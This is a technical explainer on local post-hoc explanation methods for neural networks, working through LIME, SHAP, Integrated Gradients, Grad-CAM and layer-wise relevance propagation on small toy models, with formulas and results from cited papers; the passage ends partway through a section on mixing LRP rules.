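# Local Post-hoc Explanation Methods for Neural Networks Beyond LIME and SHAP

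## What a local explanation is, and what LIME and SHAP assume

A local explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a classifier labelled a photograph "cow" or why a credit model turned down an applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. Much of the demand for local explanations comes from neural networks, because a network computes its output from millions or billions of internal numbers called weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why a particular photograph got its label.

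The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. Both return one number for each feature, which is a piece of the input treated as a unit, such as an applicant's age, a word, or a patch of pixels. Other researchers, some of them before LIME, have developed other kinds of explanation, such as if-then rules, small changes to the input that would flip the output, or diagrams of a network's internal steps. Most of these alternatives drop an assumption that LIME and SHAP make.

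### The basic terms

A local explanation usually explains a single number. A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand scores, and the user has to pick one to explain. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines this number, f(x), as the score of one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, uses the probability instead.

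A post-hoc method explains a model after training, without changing it. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) contrasts post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable by design, and describes them as attractive because they let researchers keep an accurate but opaque network. A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or internal activity. The same code then works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a model on someone else's server.

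An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the task as distributing the prediction score for a specific input among its features. The scores can be positive or negative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A contribution is measured relative to a reference, and many methods use a baseline input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image or a row of zeros.

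Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that other authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that a classifier may learn to detect cows by the grass around them. For such a classifier, a heat map that outlines the cow would be more plausible than one that highlights the grass, but less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who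 understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues is a common automatic check on faithfulness. It removes features in order of attributed importance, for example by painting pixels a constant grey, and records the model's score after each removal. A steep fall in the score suggests that the explanation is faithful, though the test has rival versions and known faults.

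### A model with two switches

A toy model makes it possible to check each method against a known answer. The two-switch model has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 when x1 and x2 are both on and 0 in every other case. The model answers "yes" when f exceeds 0.5, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). The correct account fits in a sentence: the answer is "yes" because x1 and x2 are both on, and x3 has nothing to do with it.

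The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when a single feature is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) writes it as u(D) − u(D∖{i}), where D is the full set of features and u gives the model's output when only some of them are present. Turning off either x1 or x2 drops the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, while x3 scores 0. These scores identify the right features, but they sum to 2 when the output is only 1, because x1 and x2 are both necessary and each is credited with the whole output.

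Redundancy produces the opposite error. Another model, the either-switch model, outputs 1 when at least one of x1 and x2 is on. At (1, 1, 1), removing either switch alone leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out score is 0 and the explanation contains no reason for the output. Covert and colleagues warn of the same effect in real data, where a group of correlated features can matter a great deal together while each scores close to zero.

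### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME approximates the model with a simpler one that only has to be accurate near the input being explained. It first represents the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of similar pixels ("superpixels") in an image, with each part either present or absent. It then makes altered copies by removing random parts, which for an image means greying out superpixels, and runs the original model on every copy. The rule that generates these copies is called the perturbation distribution. Finally, LIME fits a small linear model, called the surrogate, to the outputs, with more weight on copies that resemble the original, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

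Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a choice of the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy, z denotes the form the model accepts, and z′ records which parts are present or absent. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original x grows, and the kernel width σ controls how fast. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features in the explanation.

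The two-switch model has only eight possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. Give all eight the same weight and drop the penalty. The best slope for x1 is then the average output with x1 on minus the average output with x1 off, which is 1/2 − 0. The fitted surrogate is

g = −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2,

with slopes 1/2, 1/2, 0. It gives the right yes-or-no answer on all eight inputs, yet it misses the output by exactly 1/4 on every one of them, including the input it is there to explain, where it returns 3/4.

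Restoring the proximity weights changes the slopes. Let the squared distance D² count the switches that differ from (1, 1, 1). The slopes for x1 and x2 then both equal 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). A very wide kernel gives 1/2, a width of 1 gives 0.73, and a very narrow kernel gives 1, which is the leave-one-out score. The model provides no basis for choosing one width over another. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) lists the choice of width among LIME's main weaknesses, particularly with many features. It cites theoretical work by Garreau and von Luxburg in which changing one LIME parameter makes the slope of an important feature vanish.

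A rough surrogate can still expose a badly broken model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal a problem, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

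### SHAP: a fair division of the output

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. Features take the part of players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and d the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all the orders.

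With an all-zero baseline, "absent" means that the switch is off. The calculation for x1 in the two-switch model has four terms:

| Features already present | Weight | Change when x1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| x3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The total is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. By symmetry, x2 also gets 1/2, and x3 gets 0. These attributions sum to 1, the difference between the output and the baseline output, so they satisfy the completeness requirement, which leave-one-out scores violate.

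Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this division, the Shapley value, is the only one that meets three conditions among explanations that add up one number per present feature. The total must match the model's output (they call this local accuracy), a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. They also found the weights that make a LIME-style linear fit return Shapley values exactly, a procedure called KernelSHAP. It gives infinite weight to the copy with every feature present and the copy with every feature absent, which forces the surrogate to be exact at both. LIME's own weights come from a rule of thumb and guarantee neither Shapley values nor exactness at those two copies.

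The unweighted fit and SHAP agree on the two-switch model, but they can differ when there are more switches. Covert and colleagues note that equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages over sets of features instead of orders. If a model outputs 1 only when three switches are all on, SHAP gives each switch 1/3, while the unweighted fit gives each 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unexplained.

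The uniqueness result holds only once v(S) has been defined, and the choice of definition matters more than the theorem. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, then approximate it by assuming that features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue several other definitions and find that they give very different results. In the toy model, the baseline (1, 0, 0) gives attributions of 0, 1, 0, since only x2 and x3 differ from the input and x3 has no effect. Averaging over all eight inputs as baselines instead gives 3/8, 3/8, 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can produce counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

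The conditional definition, which Lundberg and Lee start from, can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and x3 always equals x2 in the data. Knowing x3 then reveals x2, so the attributions are 5/12 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and x3. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model of diabetes progression, which used three of ten features, conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Their Baseline Shapley method, which replaces absent features with baseline values, gave those seven zero.

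Some of the difficulty remains even when the features are independent. Amoukou and Brunel study a model that uses x1 and x2 when a sixth feature is negative, and x3 and x4 when it is positive. For an input on the negative side, x3 and x4 have no influence on the output, yet their Shapley values are generally not zero, even with exact computation. This is because the average includes feature sets that omit the sixth feature, and for those sets the model's other branch also contributes. They prove a similar result for a general class of piecewise linear models, and argue that it carries over to ReLU networks. The scores are defensible as a comparison with typical inputs, many of which use the other branch, but they are wrong as a list of what the model used on this input, which is how most people will read them.

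### Five assumptions

LIME and SHAP both assume that contributions add up. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as the premise behind every heat map, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The two-switch model breaks the premise because neither switch contributes anything without the other. At (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, SHAP gives the either-switch model the same values as the two-switch model, 1/2, 1/2, 0, and so does the unweighted linear fit. Both models therefore receive the same explanation, even though one requires both switches and the other requires only one.

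Both methods also assume that the input features are suitable for explaining the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because a list of present and absent patches cannot express that the tint determined the label. Even suitable features involve arbitrary choices about how to encode them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, KernelSHAP's score for age shifted by a large amount relative to its sampling noise for 45% to 94% of the 120 people, with no change in the predicted class. However, the ranking of features hardly changed, and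 Patel notes that the model did receive a different input, so the shifts cannot be attributed to the explainer alone.

LIME and SHAP also assume that the altered copies are meaningful inputs for the model. All eight inputs of the two-switch model are legitimate, but real data rarely allow every combination of values. Patel notes that LIME, applied to a table with one yes-or-no column per occupation, creates people with two occupations or none. KernelSHAP inserts one person's values into another person's record. Training does not ensure that the model gives sensible outputs for such inputs, yet the explanation depends on those outputs.

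A model-agnostic method also assumes that the model's internals can be ignored. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if one adds up the switches in a single unit and the other has memorised a table of eight answers. This difference may not matter to an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know what a network has learned. Testing more altered copies of the input cannot reveal it.

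The last assumption is that it is practical to run the model many times. Leave-one-out needs one altered copy per feature, whereas exact Shapley values need every subset of features, which means eight subsets for the toy model and more than a million for twenty features. Sampling reduces the number, but it remains high. With twelve features, Patel used 1,500 subsets for each KernelSHAP explanation and averaged each subset over 40 background records. This required 60,000 altered inputs and took about 2.5 seconds on a forest chosen for its speed. LIME used 5,000 copies per explanation, and its scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as KernelSHAP's. On 2016 hardware, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest and around ten minutes for one of Google's Inception image network. Language models add to the computation because every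 altered prompt requires a new run of the model. *llmSHAP* (2025) treats these repeated runs as inherent to attribution over input features, and finds that a shortcut such as considering only a sliding window of features saves time but loses the guarantees that were the reason for using Shapley values.

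## Explanations from gradients with Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME and SHAP need many runs of the model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the network itself can get a first explanation from a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how each weight should change. When applied to the pixels of an image instead of the weights, this calculation gives the gradient, which is how fast the score of a chosen class changes as each pixel gets brighter. Gradient methods build their explanations from this quantity, so they are not model-agnostic.

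### The plain gradient and saturation

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. Gradient times input extends this to other models by multiplying each feature's gradient by its value. On the two-switch model at (1, 1, 1), the gradients are 1, 1 and 0, and so are the products. These match the leave-one-out scores and sum to 2, although the output is 1. The difference comes from the constant −1 inside the ReLU, which belongs to no feature. In ReLU networks without such constants, the products add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey note that in these networks one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores.

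A worse failure occurs where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, and it also occurs in real classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photograph in from black and recorded the output of the image network Inception V4. The score for the correct class rose steeply near the start and had almost stopped changing by the time the photograph was fully visible.

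### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, collects gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. It draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

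The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. For the saturated function, take a baseline of 0, cut the line from 0 to 2 into four equal steps, and compute the gradient at the middle of each:

| Step | x | f(x) | Gradient |
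|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. When there are only a few points, their placement affects the result. The formula in the original paper samples the end of each step, and with five steps it gives 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in the output, and to add steps if the two differ.

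On the two-switch model, the output at each point (α, α, α) on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is ReLU(2α − 1). Along the first half of the line, the ReLU is off and every gradient is 0. Along the second half, x1 and x2 each have a gradient of 1. The attributions are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 0, the same as SHAP's. The either-switch model gets the same scores as the two-switch model, as it does with SHAP. It can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), so x1 and x2 each have a gradient of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which also averages to 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

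The scores can still expose faults. The same researchers found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer in a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to discover that a flaw in the architecture kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

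### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering images. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom at x = 2 in the example above. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores, such as x3 in the two-switch model. Integrated Gradients satisfies the dummy axiom because the gradient for such a feature is zero everywhere.

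Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at the rate

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and each feature's attribution is its part of that total. This guarantees sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others don't change along the path and get zero attribution, so that feature's attribution equals the total change.

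Implementation invariance holds because a gradient depends only on the function, however the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks to show that this is not trivial:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference activation back through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. The paper reports that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also gives different attributions for the two networks. This counterexample contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list the standard forms of DeepLIFT and LRP as invariant.

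*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom because attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture. That is a good reason only when the question is about the function rather than how the network computes it.

### Choosing the baseline and the path

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives a score of zero to every feature that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore score zero, however much the classifier relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues show this effect in a photograph and describe a more worrying version for medical data. A blood sugar reading of 0 would be fatal, but an all-zero baseline gives it an attribution of 0. A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects.

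Several alternative baselines address the blind spot, where Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. One sets each baseline pixel as far as possible from its actual value, which removes the blind spot, but the baseline then contains a lot of information about the image. A blurred copy of the image better matches the intuitive idea of missing information, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise has blind spots wherever a noisy pixel matches the image, so it works better when attributions are averaged over many draws. Expected Gradients averages over baselines taken from the training data, much as KernelSHAP averages over background records, and needs more samples to converge.

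Sturmfels and colleagues found no single best baseline. Baselines from training images and from uniform noise did well when they removed the highest-scoring pixels, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something, and the test may favour a baseline that uses the same kind of replacement. The choice of baseline can still change how well a method scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with the image network ResNet18. On a measure where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

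The straight line is also a choice, since any path between the same endpoints satisfies completeness. In the two-switch model, a path that turns on x1 before x2 gives x1 nothing and x2 the whole output, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value also treats them alike, by averaging over every order of switching, but it can give a different answer. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x1, which is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

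Other researchers have changed the path to obtain cleaner maps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) attributes the speckle in many maps to noisy gradients gathered along one fixed line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses a path that changes the least important pixels first, and shows less speckle around a photographed flower pot. SmoothGrad reduces speckle without a path, by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. If the gradients keep their signs, this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so the cleaner map describes a slightly different function from the original model.

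A clean map may also misrepresent what the network relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues used a network that classified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by relying on a patch in the top left corner, whose brightness encoded the correct label. An edge detector produced an attractive outline of the digit, while Expected Gradients highlighted the corner.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different weakness of pixel maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, earlier gradient methods produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping instead explains the output in terms of the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly a pattern is present at each position. Filters in late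 layers tend to respond to object parts. The layers after the last convolutional layer usually discard position, so it is the deepest layer that still represents both what is in the image and where.

Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and y the score of the chosen class before its conversion to a probability. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each map to obtain one weight per map:

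wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

M(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ).

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each two by two cells. The first has the value 4 at the top left, where the cat is, and the second has the value 3 at the bottom right, where the dog is. All other cells are 0. If the average gradients of the "cat" score are 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, and the ReLU leaves only the cat's cell. For "dog", the feature maps stay the same but the gradients change. Average gradients of −0.1 and 0.6 give −0.4 and 1.8, so the ReLU leaves only the dog's cell. Grad-CAM's maps are specific to a class because the gradients depend on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target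 object.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because they have only as many cells as the feature maps. In VGG, a widely used image network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel block of a standard 224 by 224 photograph. Such a map can locate a cat but cannot show that the network labelled it a "tiger cat" because of its stripes. To add detail, the Grad-CAM paper multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that later did badly in weight-randomisation tests.

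The averaging step is exact only for some networks. An earlier method, CAM, required a network whose class score is a weighted sum of the averages of its feature maps. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every position of a map, so averaging loses no information and Grad-CAM recovers CAM's weights up to a constant factor. In other networks, a map's gradient could be +1 on the left half and −1 on the right. The gradients would then average to 0, and the map would vanish from the explanation even though both halves affect the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) explains that HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying activations and gradients position by position. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) concludes that the many other variants improve different parts of the calculation and that none is best overall.

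The original evidence for Grad-CAM's faithfulness is modest. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting drops in score with the maps. The rank correlation was only 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The method was more convincing as a diagnostic tool. A network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses reached only 82% accuracy on a test set, and the maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In its training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

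In another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper, the cat-and-dog photograph was altered imperceptibly until the network was over 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM still located the cat and the dog, which the paper presents as robustness. But the result also means that the method can draw a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. The map explains the score of whichever class the user selects, so a user who looks only at the map for "cat" would not learn that the classifier had failed.

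### Gradients in transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix information between tokens. These models have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers who apply Grad-CAM rearrange the tokens into a grid and use the grid as a feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Many of these papers treat the adaptation as trivial and don't specify which layer or gradient they used or how they rebuilt the grid, so two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different calculations.

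Gradients add information to attention. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) ran the deletion test on the 196 patches of ImageNet photographs twice, removing the most important patches first and then the least important first. It scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two score curves. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers without using gradients, scored 0.269. Relevance propagation scored 0.340, and AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.369. The paper's own method, BiCAM, scored highest at 0.382, but AGCAM was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first.

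Researchers have also applied Integrated Gradients between the layers of language models, where choosing a baseline is again a problem. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) splits each layer of BERT-base, a small language model, into its attention part and the processing that follows, then checks whether the product of the two parts' attributions matches the attributions for the whole layer. The agreement depended largely on the baseline for the attention part. Switching between the two best baselines for the later part changed the measured distance by only about 0.001. The best attention baseline replaces every token with the one under study. That token then equals its own baseline and scores zero, so some of the paper's variants estimate its contribution separately.

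*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability of a predicted word among the layers so that the parts sum exactly to the total. When Llama-3.2-1B answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the word "capital" receives 0.96 of its probability by layer 12, whereas the two halves of "Hanoi" receive most of theirs in layers 15 and 16. However, each integral reduces to the difference between the probabilities that an existing technique, the logit lens, reads out at two successive chosen layers, so *IG-Lens* adds no information to those readings. The calculation also ignores any effect that a layer has through later layers. The parts can sum to the total even if the credit went to the wrong layers, and Nguyen has proposed, but not yet carried out, a test of whether disabling the credited layers lowers the probability most.

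Integrated Gradients did less well in intervention tests on a larger model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used attributions to select the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. They then set all the other candidate neurons to their average values and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Integrated Gradients, with ten backward passes, did worse in almost all settings than RelP, which is related to relevance propagation and needs only one pass. About 200 neurons selected with RelP reproduced the behaviour almost completely.

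The same researchers compared methods on a benchmark for finding the larger components responsible for a task, where lower scores are better and random selection scores 0.74. A plain gradient method and RelP both averaged 0.08, while two versions of Integrated Gradients, which require extra passes through the network, averaged 0.10 and 0.16. Both versions matched the plain gradient on the simpler tasks and fell behind mainly on multiple-choice questions.

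## Layer-wise relevance propagation in image classifiers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs only one backward pass, but it sends back the output score instead of a gradient. It divides the score among the neurons just below the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. Each neuron's or pixel's share is its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for neural networks and for some older image classifiers. In its best-known success, LRP showed that one of the older classifiers relied on a copyright tag to detect horses.

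### Passing the score back

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If input i has the value xᵢ and its connection to neuron j has the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the neuron's sum zⱼ. The basic rule passes on the neuron's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

A small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the arithmetic:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(3x1 − x2), output = 2h1 − h2.

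For the input (1, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the output is 5, which is also the output's relevance. h1 contributes 6 to the output and h2 contributes −1, so those are their relevances. x1 supplies one third of the sum at h1 and x2 supplies two thirds, so h1 passes its relevance to them in those proportions. At h2, x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −2, for a sum of 1, so h2 passes 3 times its relevance to x1 and −2 times its relevance to x2.

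| Neuron | Relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| h2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The relevance adds up to 5 in every layer, as conservation requires. The result also equals gradient times input, with gradients of −1 and 3. This match, noted earlier for ReLU networks, occurs because an active neuron's relevance under the basic rule is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron. Dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation and leaves the ordinary chain rule.

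Bach and colleagues point out that many explanations satisfy conservation, meaning that their relevance scores add up to the classifier's output, and that some of these explanations are meaningless. One of their examples divides the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the classifier 3x1 − x2 at (1, 2), this gives 0.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2. The scores add up to the output of 1, but x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give even simpler examples, such as spreading the score evenly over the image or assigning all of it to the first pixel. Whether an LRP map is meaningful therefore depends on the rule that divides the relevance.

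### The main rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If x2 were 2.99 instead of 2, h2 would be 0.01, and it would pass on 300 times its relevance to x1 and −299 times its relevance to x2. Most of the other rules are designed to limit this instability. The table gives the fraction of h2's relevance that each rule passes on at the original input (1, 2). A superscript plus or minus sign marks the positive or negative part of a number.

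| Rule | Fraction passed to input i | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢ / z | 3 | −2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | zᵢ / (z ± ε) | 1.5 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | xᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖ + γwₖ⁺) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | α zᵢ⁺ / Σₖ zₖ⁺ − β zᵢ⁻ / Σₖ zₖ⁻ | 2 | −1 |
| Positive-weight | xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺ | 1 | 0 |

The epsilon rule moves the denominator z away from zero by adding ε when z is positive and subtracting it when z is negative. This absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. The gamma rule boosts positive weights. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, and conserves relevance if α − β = 1 and both kinds of contribution are present. Bach and colleagues write this rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. The positive-weight rule ignores negative weights. It is the gamma rule with an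 infinite γ, and for non-negative inputs it is also the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

If the small network keeps the basic rule at its output but uses the positive-weight rule below it, h1 still passes on 2 and 4, while h2 passes its −1 entirely to x1. The scores become 1 and 4 instead of −1 and 6, so x1 changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it. If the lower layer uses the gamma rule instead, the sign of x1's score flips at γ = 1/3.

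Both signs are defensible. Raising x1 slightly lowers the output, which fits the −1, but setting x1 to zero also lowers it, from 5 to 4, which fits the +1. A reader who sees only a red or blue pixel cannot tell which of these facts it reflects.

The two-switch model shows how a neuron's constant term, or bias, is handled. At (1, 1, 1) the inputs contribute 1, 1 and 0, and the bias is −1. The epsilon rule with a negligible ε gives the inputs scores of 1, 1 and 0 and assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute this remainder over the inputs. An equal split gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which restores the correct total but assigns a nonzero score to x3, a switch that has no effect on the output. The positive-weight rule gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

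The either-switch model shows how LRP violates implementation invariance. Two ways of writing it agree on all eight inputs:

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

We again apply the basic rule at the output and the positive-weight rule below it. In the first version, the ReLU is off at (1, 1, 1), so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and every switch scores 0. In the second version, the two ReLUs have relevances of 2 and −1, and each splits its relevance evenly between x1 and x2, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0. The switches affect the first version only by keeping the ReLU off, and these rules send no relevance through a neuron whose output is zero.

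### Why practitioners mix rules

Most practitioners choose a rule for each type of layer. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a widely used recipe from Kohlbrenner and colleagues. It applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers, usually near the output, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) combines the basic, epsilon and gamma rules.

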